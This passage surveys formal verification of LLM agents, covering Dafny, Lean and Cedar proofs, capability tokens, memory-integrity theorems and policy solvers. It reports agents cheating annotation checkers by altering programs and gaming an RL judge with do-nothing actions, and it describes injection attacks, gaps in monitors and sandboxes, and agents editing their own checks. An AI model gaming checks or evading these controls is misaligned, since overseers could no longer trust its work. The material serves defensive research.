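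Adding a general shell to the agent's actions weakens the guarantee far more. Suppose the refund agent's action type gains `RunShell(command)`. A policy that permits every command is easy to prove but rules nothing out, and a policy that forbids every command makes the action useless. Any policy in between has to allow or reject a command based on its text, but the command can download and run a second program whose text the policy doesn't cover.

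A command could also contact the payment provider directly. The event would then be "ran a command", and the recorded spending would stay at 43,000 while money left the account. PocketFlow's invariant about tools would still hold, because the shell is an allowed tool. The shop would then depend on whatever sandbox surrounds the shell for protection.

So the independence claim is sound when the interface is narrow and the exclusivity assumption holds. Nobody can yet infer from PocketFlow how much proof work a large framework would take. Moon and Varshney name interfaces with dozens of action types as the next test of the method.

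### Checking the output before use

Under the arbitrary-output assumption, the rest of the program can rely only on the answer's type. This is enough for a gatekeeper, which can always refuse, but awkward for a program that has to compute something with the answer. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each model call its own contract and enforces it while the program runs.

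Their subject is the self-evolving agent, in which a planner model writes the agent's program, tries it out, revises it and may retrain the models that the program calls. The user supplies a precondition Φ on the input and a postcondition Ψ on the input and output. The program f must satisfy

for every input x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x))

Among the programs that do, SEVerA looks for the one with the highest score on the task.

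The planner's program may not call a model directly. Each call goes through a wrapper, which Banerjee and colleagues call a Formally Guarded Generative Model:

1. A short program builds the prompt from the inputs.
2. The model answers, and another short program can strip out its reasoning.
3. A checker evaluates the contract on the actual inputs and the answer. If the contract holds, the wrapper returns the answer.
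4. If it doesn't, the wrapper tells the model which conditions failed and asks again, for at most five attempts in the experiments.
5. If every attempt fails, a fallback program computes the result without the model.

Dafny proves in advance that the fallback meets the contract. As with `CheckedRefund`, the proof for the wrapper then has two cases, one where the result passed the check and one where it came from the fallback. The contract therefore holds for any model with any parameters, including after retraining. However, a program must be able to evaluate the contract on given values, so the contract can't include a "for all x" condition.

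One of their examples shows how contracts on model calls support a proof about a whole program. The task is to recover a formula from noisy data, given that the formula is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for x above 1. The planner proposes a·x^d, where small neural networks supply a and d. Contracts keep a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8, and the fallback moves any value outside its range to the nearest end of that range.

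If x is at most 1, then d ≤ 0.8 makes x^d at least x^0.8. If x is at least 1, then d ≥ 0.5 makes x^d at least √x. Multiplying by a ≥ 1 can't lower either result, so Dafny accepts the program before any training. It rejected an earlier candidate, a·x + b with a and b between 0 and 1, which would return zero everywhere if both were zero. Training then settled on a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, which is very close to the true formula, √(1.23x).

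Dafny accepts the facts about powers in this argument without proof. Users supply a library of functions with contracts and axioms, and Banerjee and colleagues assume that the contracts are correct and that the functions terminate without side effects. Under one of the printed axioms, a larger exponent never gives a larger power for any x up to 1. This is true for positive x but not for x = −2, since (−2)¹ is −2 and (−2)² is 4. The example needs the axiom only for positive x, and a restriction on the power function may rule out the other cases, so the result is probably unaffected. However, Dafny would not detect that such an axiom is false.

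The checking functions matter more, because they determine what the contract means. In another task, the agent adds annotations to a Dafny program so that it verifies. The contract requires that the output parses and that a function called `noDiff` finds no change apart from annotations. The fallback returns the program unchanged, and `noDiff` is covered by an axiom that a program never differs from itself. Dafny doesn't examine the code of `noDiff`. Banerjee and colleagues report that earlier checkers, which compared programs as strings, missed agents that cheated by altering the program, for instance by changing a variable's starting value. The theorem could have been proved just as easily with one of those checkers in place of `noDiff`, and the agents could have kept cheating. SEVerA also runs its verified programs as Python, so it assumes that Dafny's translation to Python is correct.

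The experiments covered two sets of Dafny programs to annotate, customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, and school mathematics problems whose answers are formulas:

| Task | Rule violations by the model alone | Success of the best earlier method | Success of SEVerA | Results supplied by the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 8.1% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 10.3% | 81.6% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
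| τ²-bench, retail | 76.3% | 42.2% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 68.4% | 39.4% | 52.6% | 21.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 10.6% | 44.7% | 66.0% | 2.1% |

SEVerA's own outputs broke no rule in any of these tasks. The experiments measure violations against the same specification that the agents enforce, so this result follows from the design and isn't independent evidence that the checkers are right.

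The success rates are more informative. With the constraints, the agent never broke a rule but still failed to resolve nearly half of the airline requests. Without them, the same procedure resolved 44.7% of the requests and broke rules in 25.5% of the conversations, so the constraints seem to help the search find a more successful agent as well as prevent violations. But at most 40 airline conversations were left for testing, so the 13-point gain over Agent-C, an earlier system that checks each tool call against the airline's rules, amounts to about five conversations.

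A wrapper of this kind would add little to the refund agent, because `decide` already checks the model's proposal and `Deny` is always available as a fallback. Contracts on model calls are more useful where later code calculates with the answer, as in the formula example.

### Assuming that each step works

In *Lean4Agent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume that the model's output satisfies given postconditions. They study workflows, which are written plans that divide a task, such as fixing a bug, into steps. Each step has an instruction for the model and lists of the variables the step reads and writes. Their Lean library examines a workflow in three layers.

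The first layer checks the structure and needs no assumption about the model. In one faulty workflow, four searches ran in parallel and a later step read their results, but no step had collected them. The check reports that the later step reads variables that aren't available to it.

In the second layer, each step has preconditions and postconditions. A postcondition might require that a variable contains structured data in a particular format, or that the evidence for a repair is available to later steps. Lean checks that the preconditions of each step follow from what the earlier steps have established. This only makes sense if the steps achieve their postconditions, which is what the LLMExec assumption provides. For a step v and a collection F of facts that hold before it:

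F satisfies pre(v) ⇒ there is an F′ = LLM(v, F) that satisfies post(v)

F′ is the collection of facts after the step. Wang and colleagues call this a modelling assumption and defend it by arguing that language models usually do well on short tasks.

Read literally, the formula is weak because it means that the model can produce a good outcome, whereas the containment theorem covers every outcome. For a ten-step workflow, it shows that some possible run gets all ten steps right. If each step succeeded 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would succeed in about 82% of runs. For the refund agent, the assumption would allow a step "decide whether the customer deserves the refund" with the postcondition that the decision is correct, and every later step could rely on that postcondition.

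A language model also writes the pre- and postconditions from the plain-language instructions. When Wang and colleagues checked 12 workflows by hand, they found that 36 of the 1,460 conditions were wrong, mostly because they were too lenient. Correcting them did not change any verdicts.

The third layer checks after a run whether each step achieved its postconditions. Lean or other program code can evaluate 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions. Another language model judges the remaining 158 (about 11%), such as whether the run contains enough evidence that a repair is complete. This layer can expose a failure of LLMExec on a particular run, but it depends on that model's judgment for those conditions, and any harmful action has already taken place.

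### What the reported gains measure

*Lean4Agent*'s headline result is a 14.80% improvement on software repair. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 candidate workflows. Wang and colleagues picked three at random that passed the second layer and three that failed it, and ran all six with five different models on 50 hard problems from SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues. The passing workflows solved 58.27% of the problems on average and the failing ones 43.47%, a difference of 14.80 percentage points, or a relative gain of about 34%. On questions about AI papers, the averages were 36.60% and 27.53%.

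The baseline is therefore the group of rejected workflows, not ordinary agents that don't use the method. Each group also has only three workflows, so one unusually poor workflow could move the average a good deal. A smaller experiment gives better evidence about the cause. In one rejected workflow, none of the steps had access to the earlier conversation, although the final check needed evidence from the repair step. Wang and colleagues changed the steps to keep the conversation, and the workflow then passed. With the corrected version, GPT-5.2 solved 62% of the 50 problems, up from 52%, and GLM-5 solved 60%, up from 48%.

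The second reported gain, 7.47%, is also in percentage points. When an accepted workflow failed on a software problem, a procedure called LeanEvolve rewrote it using the third layer's diagnosis and feedback from the benchmark's tests, then ran the new version on the same problem. This raised the share of problems solved from 56.93% to 64.40% according to the paper's text, though its tables imply a rise from about 58.27% to 65.73%. The gain compares one attempt with two, and the second benefits from the test results. Some of it may come simply from trying again.

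A fairer test of the formal diagnosis used 20 questions about AI papers that the agents had initially answered wrongly. Rewriting the workflow with the diagnosis solved about 22% of them on average, compared with about 15% when a model rewrote the workflow without the diagnosis.

These numbers are a different kind of evidence from the containment theorem. A benchmark score is an average over a sample of tasks, and the 58.27% figure comes from 750 runs, covering five models, three workflows and 50 problems. Even if none of those runs had deleted a file it shouldn't have, the true rate on similar tasks could still be as high as one in 250, by a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of runs. That bound would not apply to an attacker who plants instructions in a bug report, because the attacker would not choose similar tasks. A safety theorem about file deletion would cover the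 attacker's input too, provided its trusted base holds. But the theorem would also be true of an agent that solved none of the 50 problems, so it doesn't measure how well an agent solves them.

### Checks as training rewards

A follow-up paper, *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, October 2026), uses similar checks to train models. The model receives a reward for completing the task and another for each workflow stage whose postcondition holds. Code evaluates some postconditions, and a language model judges the rest. A separate penalty applies to tool calls that match any of a list of useless patterns, such as running the same command three times in a row.

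On SWE-Bench-Verified, the smaller of the two models solved 44.0% of the problems before training and 64.2% after. The larger one went from 83.0% to 84.2%.

In a shorter training run without the penalty, the model learned to get the judge's approval through actions that did no useful work, such as printing fixed text and repeating commands that changed nothing. It solved 49.4% of the problems instead of 56.0%. A judge that is reliable enough for inspecting ordinary runs can become unreliable once a model is rewarded for getting its approval. Even with the penalty, an audit of 1,200 training runs, done mostly by a language model, disagreed with 4.84% of the rewards for workflow stages.

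SEVerA also trains models to meet their contracts, but it keeps the checker and the fallback in the finished program, so an answer that fails its contract never reaches the rest of the code. The checks in *Lean4AgenticRL* run only during training, and the paper lists the lack of runtime verification among its limitations. Models trained this way may well make fewer mistakes, but a safety proof for an agent that uses one would still have to allow for any output.

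## Agent runtimes written in a proof assistant

The PocketFlow proof covers a dispatch loop written in Dafny, but the deployed agent runs a Python translation of it. Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so a developer can write a whole runtime in it and state theorems about the functions that run. For example, the theorem `execute_within_limits` refers to the earlier function `decideRefund` by name, and Lean compiles that same definition into the running program. In their MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian describe this as eliminating the "translation layer" between software design and verification. The compiler still has to be correct, but nobody has to write a second description of the program and argue that the two match.

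*A complete production webapp in Lean* (Butcher, 2026) describes a modest to-do list application with sign-in, a database, an assistant panel and an endpoint through which a user's own agent can work on the list. The agent presents an access token that carries permissions. The theorem `nothing_mutates_without_write` establishes that a token without the permission `todos:write` cannot reach any tool that changes anything. Another theorem establishes that a chat message is unchanged after conversion to the database format and back, which matters because the application sends the whole stored conversation to the model on every turn. A theorem like the first needs a definition of which tools change things, and neither theorem covers the database itself or the cloud service that hosts the application. Butcher also reports, from personal experience and without measurements, that coding agents produce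 better results with fewer tokens in Lean.

### Tokens as function arguments

L3M, which Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon published in September 2026, applies the same idea to a full agent runtime. It keeps an agent's conversation log, permissions and work in Git, the version-control system. Each agent has a grant that records what the agent may do, such as which network hosts it may contact and whether it may run shell commands. At startup, L3M reads the grant and creates a capability token for each kind of access the grant allows.

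A token is an ordinary Lean value that a function takes as an argument. A payment tool for the refund agent, in L3M's style, might begin like this, with `Account` and `Receipt` defined elsewhere:

```
structure PayToken where
  private mk ::
  cap : Nat

class PayEffects (m : Type → Type) where
  pay : PayToken → Account → Nat → m Receipt
```

The word `private` means that only the module with this definition can create a `PayToken`. The operation `pay` needs a token, an account and an amount, so a program that tries to pay without a token doesn't compile. The letter `m` stands for whatever machinery carries out the payment. A tool has to work for every `m`, so it can use only the operations that its type lists. For example, a tool whose type lists only `PayEffects` can't open a file.

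L3M's tokens cover files, Git, the network and other kinds of access. The network token lists the hosts the agent may contact. The web-fetching tool checks the address against this list before it makes a request, and the provider, the layer that calls the operating system, checks it again. L3M offers the model only the tools for which the agent holds tokens.

With `decide`, no theorem covered a shell that ignored the verdict. Tokens narrow this gap, because most code in the runtime can't cause an effect without one. But L3M doesn't prove that tokens can't be forged. It relies on a linter, a program that searches code for forbidden patterns, in every build. The linter reads the code after Lean has expanded aliases, so renaming a function doesn't hide it. It rejects code that creates a token outside the token's own module, or that writes a file or starts a process outside a short list of trusted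 modules. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the remaining code free of side effects.

### Grants that narrow from parent to child

An L3M agent can start a child agent and request a grant for it. L3M refuses any request that exceeds the parent's own grant, rather than trimming it to fit. No agent can issue a grant to itself. For example, if the refund agent may contact the payment provider and the courier, it can start a child that may contact only the courier. That child can't start another agent that may contact the payment provider.

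The first agent's grant doesn't always contain the grants of the agents below it, even those of its direct children. L3M's source includes a counterexample in Lean. A child receives access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. Eisenach and colleagues proved a theorem that bounds each descendant by the first agent's grant plus the branches and mail permissions of every agent above that descendant, including the first agent.

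This theorem holds for every record of grants that the agents themselves can produce, but it no longer applies once a human issues a new grant further down the tree. It also does not guarantee that an agent's grant stays within the grant of every ancestor, because a grandparent can issue a new grant to a grandchild, and L3M compares that grant only with the grandparent's.

### Programs that the agent writes

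An agent that keeps repeating the same steps can write them as a Lean program, which becomes a new tool when the agent next starts. One example from Eisenach and colleagues collects the TODO comments in a directory of source code. Ordinary code goes through the files, so the model reads only a summary instead of having to request the files and read their contents itself.

The program's type lists the kinds of access it needs, so a person can see what it could do without reading the rest. L3M accepts it only after three checks:

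1. The program must be a single expression in a restricted form, and it may not use unsafe functions, new axioms or unfinished proofs. L3M checks the form before Lean processes the program, because processing Lean source can itself run code.
2. It must use only the kinds of access that it declares. A program that fetches a web page without declaring network access doesn't compile.
3. The agent must already hold tokens for everything the program declares.

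An accepted program receives the agent's tokens but can't call the model directly or run a shell. The theorem about these programs establishes only that every function and value they name directly is on the permitted list. Eisenach and colleagues argue, with supporting tests, that the three checks together confine a malicious program, but no theorem rules out harm to the machine while Lean is loading such a program.

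These programs can also start child agents, which allows a defence against planted instructions. Suppose an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write. A program fetches a report, starts a child with no access to the project's files or the network, and asks it whether the report describes a fault in the parser. The program accepts only *yes*, *no* or *unclear*, and treats any other reply as *unclear*. The answer may be wrong, but even if instructions in the report take over the child, they can change only which of the three words the program receives. This limits their influence to log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per call, provided that timing and failures reveal nothing more.

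### Review levels and undo

L3M decides how much review a tool needs from whether anyone can undo its effects. It has four levels:

- The tool changes nothing.
- L3M can restore what was there before.
- L3M can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the effect.
- Nobody can undo the effect.

L3M computes a tool's level as the worst level among the kinds of access the tool uses. If the tool's author claims a better level, L3M doesn't start.

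File edits are on the second level, because L3M saves a file's old contents in Git before each edit. Shell commands are on the fourth. Another rule exempts a tool from review if its tokens limit every kind of access it uses, even if nobody can undo the result. An agent can fetch web pages and push code to a remote repository without review, because a human named the permitted destinations in the grant. By this rule, the refund agent could also make payments without review, since its token has a cap, even though the shop couldn't take the money back. Eisenach and colleagues accept that an exempt operation may still be harmful.

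By default, L3M sends all other calls to a second model that has no tools. This reviewer judges whether each call is safe and may suggest a substitute, such as L3M's own search tool instead of the shell command `grep`. The agent can withdraw the call, use the substitute, or defend its choice, by default for one more round. L3M asks a human only if the two models still disagree, and in an unattended session it rejects the call by default. Eisenach and colleagues support asking people less often by citing a finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. They don't treat the reviewer as a security boundary, because it can be wrong and the agent's stated reason can be incomplete.

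### What each guarantee rests on

L3M labels each of its main claims with what the proof uses: Lean's kernel alone, the evaluation of compiled code, or a named assumption about the outside world. A tool derives the label from the proof itself, so it doesn't depend on the author's description. A named assumption also appears in the theorem's statement as an explicit condition. The main guarantees are these:

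| Guarantee | What it rests on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A file tool can't name a path above the agent's directories | Lean's kernel | Symbolic links, which L3M checks at run time |
| A child's grant at its start is no wider than its parent's, and no agent grants to itself | Lean's kernel | New grants that a human issues later |
| Startup creates tokens only for access that the grant allows | Lean's kernel | Forged tokens, which the build check is meant to exclude |
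| A group of agents can't spend more than the budget of the agent at its head | Lean's kernel | Anything after the first batch of loans |
| An accepted program uses only permitted functions | Lean's kernel | Functions that it reaches indirectly, and the loading process |
| Every call that nobody can undo and no token limits goes to review | Lean's kernel | Sessions in which a human has turned review off |
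| Undoing an edit restores the file's earlier contents | Lean's kernel, and the assumption that Git returns the data it stored | Files whose saved copies Git has since deleted |

L3M's trusted base includes Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files that make system calls, the Linux kernel, four helper programs including Git, and the model provider's service. It also includes the human who writes the first grant and answers the review questions. It doesn't include the model, the contents of files or the results of tools. Because L3M runs on Linux, a flaw like Copy Fail could defeat its confinement.

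Each theorem about L3M covers one check, not a whole session. Eisenach and colleagues argue only in prose that the checks together cover a session. An agent can also edit L3M's source code, and a change that weakens a theorem's statement may well still compile. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the specification.

### One path, checked twice

Suppose an agent's files are in `/work/shop`, and an attacker plants an instruction to write to `../../home/ana/.ssh/authorized_keys`, which would let the attacker log in to Ana's account. L3M's file tools accept only values of a path type that can't represent locations outside the agent's directories. The text doesn't convert to that type, so the write never happens. The theorem covers every possible text. PocketFlow's rule about how a path begins doesn't protect against `..` in this way.

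Now suppose that `/work/shop/orders` is a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another location, in this case `/etc`. The path `orders/passwd` contains no `..` and, as text, stays within the agent's directory, so the theorem holds for it. But the theorem covers only the path's text, and whether the path leads outside the directory depends on what is on the disk when the agent opens the file. The provider therefore resolves the path at that moment and refuses to follow links, so here the guarantee depends on the provider and the Linux file system.

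Hard links, which give one file two names, leave a smaller gap. If the agent's directory already contains a hard link to a file outside it, L3M will not modify the file, but the agent can still read it.

### A crash between an effect and its record

L3M writes each action to the agent's log before starting it, and adds the result afterwards. Suppose the payment provider sends a refund of 6,000 cents, but the machine loses power before L3M records the result. After the restart, the log shows a refund with no result, just as it would if the power had failed before the payment. The customer may therefore receive 12,000 cents if the agent repeats the refund, or nothing if it doesn't.

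L3M has theorems showing that it starts each pending action only once and that a restart closes unfinished actions just as an interruption would. The log therefore stays consistent, but the theorems don't cover what the payment provider did.

A common remedy is to attach a unique number to each refund, so that the payment provider ignores a repeat. Before retrying, the agent could also ask the provider whether the refund went through. Eisenach and colleagues leave this to the code for each service and don't claim that an outside effect happens exactly once.

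### What the confinement costs

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work an agent can do under these limits. They used 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works in a container and automatic tests grade the result. Claude Opus 5 had three attempts of up to 75 minutes at each task. For comparison, they ran the same model in Claude Code with all permission checks turned off.

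| Setup | Tasks solved within three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt | Million tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 |
| L3M with a shell, disputed calls approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 |
| L3M with a shell, disputed calls rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 |
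| L3M without a shell or self-written programs | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 |

Without a shell, the agent has only tools that L3M exempts from review. Eisenach and colleagues conclude that these tools achieve about two thirds of what the shell does, based on scores of 27.0% and 41.7%. Measured by successful attempts, the ratio is only about half (18 against 34). Self-written programs raised the result from 24.3% to 27.0%, a difference of one task.

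L3M with a shell still did much worse than Claude Code and used far more tokens. Eisenach and colleagues attribute this to L3M's untuned prompts and tool descriptions. That is plausible, since L3M used about as many tokens with a shell as without one. However, Claude Code's shell could also reach the network, and L3M's ordinary shell tool can't.

Review nearly doubled the number of model calls but made no clear difference to the success rate. The agent and the reviewer still disagreed at the end on 2.4% of the reviewed calls, the only ones on which L3M would have consulted a human. About 6% of reviewed calls ended with the agent switching to a tool that needs no review. The benchmark grades finished work, so it doesn't test whether the confinement withstands an attack.

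### Integrity theorems for an agent's memory

An agent with persistent memory saves notes in one session and reads them in a later one. If it saves text from a malicious web page, an instruction in that text can take effect weeks later. L3M would limit what the agent could then do, but not the text's influence on what it tries to do. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that restricts this influence and proves two theorems about it in Lean.

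PerMIT labels text in memory as trusted if the user typed it and untrusted if it came from a tool, web page, file or the clipboard, regardless of content. The main model never reads untrusted text directly. Instead, it receives a handle, such as "item 7", that reveals nothing about the content. A second model with no tools can search the untrusted text, but it also returns only handles. When the main model passes a handle to a tool, PerMIT displays the exact text and the tool's name at a confirmation gate, where a human or another model accepts or rejects the call.

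The first theorem, Action Integrity, covers a fixed list of sensitive tools. Every value that reaches one of them is either something the user typed or something the user accepted, byte for byte, for that tool. If the refund agent finds a bank account number in an old email, it can't pay that account until the user has accepted exactly those digits for the payment tool. The theorem holds for runs of any length and, as in Moon and Varshney's proof, when the main model is an arbitrary function.

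Each approval covers one value for one tool, not the whole call. If someone approves account A and an amount of 500 cents one day, then account B and 9,000 cents the next, the agent may pay 9,000 cents to account A because each value has been approved. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody reviews such combinations, and that approving whole transactions would require extending the model.

The second theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂. They have the same main model, typed input, random draws and schedule, but their untrusted memory may be completely different. DT stands for the display transcript, the record of everything that PerMIT displayed and every decision at the gate. Beh stands for the main model's behaviour, meaning its memory operations, tool calls and replies. The theorem is

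DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

The proof follows the two runs side by side:

1. At the start, the main model sees the same thing in both runs, so it chooses the same operation.
2. If PerMIT displays nothing for this operation, the main model gets back a fixed acknowledgement, a handle that depends only on earlier operations, or trusted text. Each is the same in both runs.
3. If PerMIT does display something, the equal transcripts mean that the text and the decision were the same, so the reply is the same too.
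4. The main model has again seen the same thing in both runs, and the argument repeats.

An attacker can therefore change the agent's behaviour through its memory only by changing something that is displayed. But the theorem doesn't protect against harmful text that someone reads and accepts.

### What PerMIT trusts, and what Lean checks

The trusted parts of PerMIT include the input channel that distinguishes typed from pasted text, the list of sensitive tools, the parser, the interpreter for memory operations, the code that draws the confirmation display, and the audit log. Action Integrity also assumes that whoever accepts a value intends it to be used that way.

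PerMIT's theorems are about an executable interpreter written in Lean. Jiang and colleagues note that their proofs don't show that a deployed PerMIT system matches this interpreter, so the interpreter is still a model separate from the deployed program. L3M's theorems, in contrast, are about code in the deployed runtime. Jiang and colleagues also list ten differences between the Lean version of PerMIT and the version in their paper. For instance, Lean checks the rules for approving a batch of values separately, and only an argument on paper connects them to the theorems about whole runs. The proofs about sharing memory between users also exist only on paper.

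Writing the Lean version nevertheless exposed mistakes in the original design. One was to relabel an approved item as trusted. This would have shown the main model an identifier that the attacker could influence, for example by adding untrusted items beforehand. PerMIT now makes a fresh copy of the item and numbers trusted items separately.

Jiang and colleagues' Lean files contain theorems, which Lean's kernel checks, and tests. A line beginning with `#guard` runs one calculation during the build, which fails if the result is false. For the refund function, a `#guard` could confirm that a refund of 8,000 gets `escalate` when the agent has already refunded 43,000. Unlike a theorem, this test covers only that case and also relies on Lean's evaluator. PerMIT tests eight scenarios this way, including a blocked injection.

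A successful build doesn't guarantee complete proofs either, because Lean only warns about unfinished ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore also list the axioms their main theorems depend on, where an unfinished proof would show up, and they report no unfinished proofs. For now, they provide the Lean files only on request.

Jiang and colleagues also tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that lie dormant in an agent's memory. With no defence, attacks on one of the four models succeeded up to 80% of the time, depending on the type of memory. With PerMIT and a language model at the gate, none succeeded. When the gate accepted everything, attacks succeeded 10% of the time on two of the models. These successes are consistent with Action Integrity, because a gate that accepts everything breaks its assumption about intent. Nobody has yet tested attacks that adapt to the model at the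 gate, and Jiang and colleagues list this as an open question.

### PunkGo, a trusted kernel without a machine-checked proof

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a Rust program that keeps a tamper-evident log of an agent's actions. Zhang calls its trusted part a kernel, although it is an ordinary process and is unrelated to Lean's proof-checking kernel. The paper states five properties, including that nobody can change an entry after the kernel writes it, that agents stay within their declared limits, and that no budget falls below zero.

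The paper's first assumption is that this kernel's code correctly implements the design, although the paper calls the kernel "verified" at one point. The evidence consists of proof sketches and tests. In the budget test, an agent with 100 units attempted changes that required 15 units each. Six succeeded, and PunkGo refused the seventh because only 10 units remained. Zhang leaves a machine-checked proof in Verus to future work.

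Such a proof would make the log more reliable but wouldn't ensure that the agent's reports are true. The agent, not PunkGo, runs each command and then submits the exit code and fingerprints of the input and output. PunkGo checks that these have the right format, but not that they match what happened. If an agent runs a forbidden command and never reports it, the log has no entry for it. The same is true if the agent runs a permitted command but crashes before reporting it.

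## Decision rules in analysable policy languages

Verifying new decision logic in a general-purpose language may require someone to find new invariants. A developer can instead write the decision rules in a small policy language. These languages leave out general loops and most other features that make programs hard to reason about, so a tool can translate their policies into formulas that a solver can handle.

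### The refund rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for rules about who may do what. An application sends Cedar a request, which consists of a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource and a context with further facts. Cedar answers *Allow* or *Deny*. The refund rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"Refund",
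  resource
)
when {
  0 < context.amount &&
  context.amount <= 10000 &&
  context.spent + context.amount <= 50000
};
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does, and otherwise denies it. It has no third result like `Escalate` in the Dafny function `decide`, so it denies a refund that would exceed the daily limit. The shop could define a second action, `AskForRefund`, with its own policy, and request that action when Cedar denies the refund.

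Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error, for instance when the request has no `amount`. That is harmless here, since Cedar denies any request without a valid `permit`. But suppose the shop had permitted all refunds and added a `forbid` for amounts over 10,000. Cedar would then allow a request without an amount, because it would ignore the `forbid`. Cedar's validator guards against this by checking policies against a schema, a description of the data that each request must contain. The check helps only if the application's requests follow the schema.

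### Finding a request that separates two policies

Suppose someone tidies up the policy and removes `0 < context.amount`, on the grounds that refunds are always positive. To find out whether this matters, a tool asks the solver for a request that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't:

(amount ≤ 10,000 ∧ spent + amount ≤ 50,000) ∧ ¬(0 < amount ∧ amount ≤ 10,000 ∧ spent + amount ≤ 50,000)

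The first bracket is the new policy and the second is the old one. If the first is true, the second can be false only when the amount is zero or negative. One solution is amount = −3,000 and spent = 43,000, the same negative refund that caused the earlier problem. The tool then swaps the two policies and runs the query again. This query has no solution, so the new policy allows everything the old one did, and more. If neither query had a solution, the policies would be equivalent.

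In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) call the translation done by the symbolic compiler, which writes these formulas, sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the solver finds no difference, there is none, and completeness means that any difference it finds is real. Decidability means that some procedure always reaches an answer, whereas the solver may not reach one for the formulas from a Dafny program. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) report that they chose the language's features with this translation in mind.

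### The running total needs code outside the policy

The policy can read `context.spent` but can't change it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes Cedar as stateless by design, meaning it keeps nothing from one request to the next. A solver can therefore prove that any single approved refund fits within the limit, given the total in the request. It can't prove from the policy alone that a day's refunds stay within the limit, which the Dafny lemma `StaysWithinLimit` established.

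If the shell pays out 6,000 and fails to record it, the next request still contains a total of 43,000. Cedar then allows another 7,000, and the customers have received 56,000. The ordering rule has the same problem, since other code must record which orders the agent has looked up. The shop could keep the rule for each refund in Cedar and use Dafny to verify the function that updates the total. That proof would again need induction, but only for a few lines of code.

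### A proved model and tested production code

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean. It includes the evaluator, which runs a policy on a request, the authorizer, which combines the results, and the validator. They proved seven properties of it:

- If any `forbid` policy applies, the answer is *Deny*.
- If no `permit` policy applies, the answer is *Deny*.
- If the answer is *Allow*, some `permit` policy applied.
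- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- When Cedar selects only the policies relevant to a request, to save time, it reaches the same decision as with all of them.
- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error.
- Every function in the model terminates.

None of these properties concerns a particular shop's rules. A policy that permitted every refund would satisfy all seven.

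The Lean model has 1,673 lines and its proofs have 5,714, but applications run a separate Rust implementation of about 15,700 lines. Disselkoen and colleagues considered deploying C code generated from Lean, but expected it to be hard to debug and maintain. They also considered verifying the Rust code directly, but judged the tools available in 2024 too limited. They chose differential testing, in which a program generates random inputs, runs both the model and the Rust code on them, and reports any disagreement.

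The generator creates a schema first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that use the data. Purely random inputs would be nearly useless, because most random policies refer to things that don't exist and Cedar would reject them early. Even with this approach, about a third of the conditions in a typical run were just *true* or *false*, so the developers added another generator for richer expressions. The tests run for six hours a day per target and cover millions of inputs for most targets.

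Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and random testing exposed 21 more across Cedar. Ten of the 21 were disagreements between the Rust code and the Lean model. In one, the Lean model wrongly rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured string length in different units, and the developers dropped the string-length feature because it would have confused users. The other 11 came from testing the Rust code alone, for example by printing a policy, parsing it again and checking that nothing had changed.

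Testing also missed some bugs. The Rust evaluator implemented the `in` operation incorrectly, and the generators never produced an input that revealed the error. Such an error is especially serious in an authorization language because `in` decides whether someone belongs to a group. The tests also missed a case in which the validator never finished, which the termination proof exposed. The developers have fixed these bugs, but the failure to catch them in testing shows why millions of matching answers are weaker evidence than a proof.

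Anyone who uses Cedar must still trust that the Rust code agrees with the Lean model, and must also trust the parser, which has no Lean model. Relying on a comparison of two policies also requires trust in the solver and the symbolic compiler, whose own Lean model was unfinished in 2024. The application must put correct facts in its requests and follow Cedar's decisions.

### Google's verifier for CEL

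Google announced a similar tool in August 2026 for the Common Expression Language (CEL), which many cloud systems use for access rules. The motive, according to Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026), is that AI agents now write and revise such rules and may fit them to the existing tests while getting other inputs wrong.

One of Google's examples, as Digital Magazin's *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* describes it, starts from a rule that opens two ports, and only in production:

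```
(is_prod && port == 80) || (is_prod && port == 443)
```

An agent shortens a rule to `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`. In CEL, `&&` binds more tightly than `||`, so the new rule opens port 443 outside production too. The verifier checks the rule with the solver Z3 and reports a counterexample in which `is_prod` is false and `port` is 443.

The tool can also check a rule against a stated requirement. In another example, the rule must refuse any request that has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator. The verifier finds a privileged program that the rule would admit to production anyway. Such a requirement is useful when there is no trusted older version of the rule to compare with.

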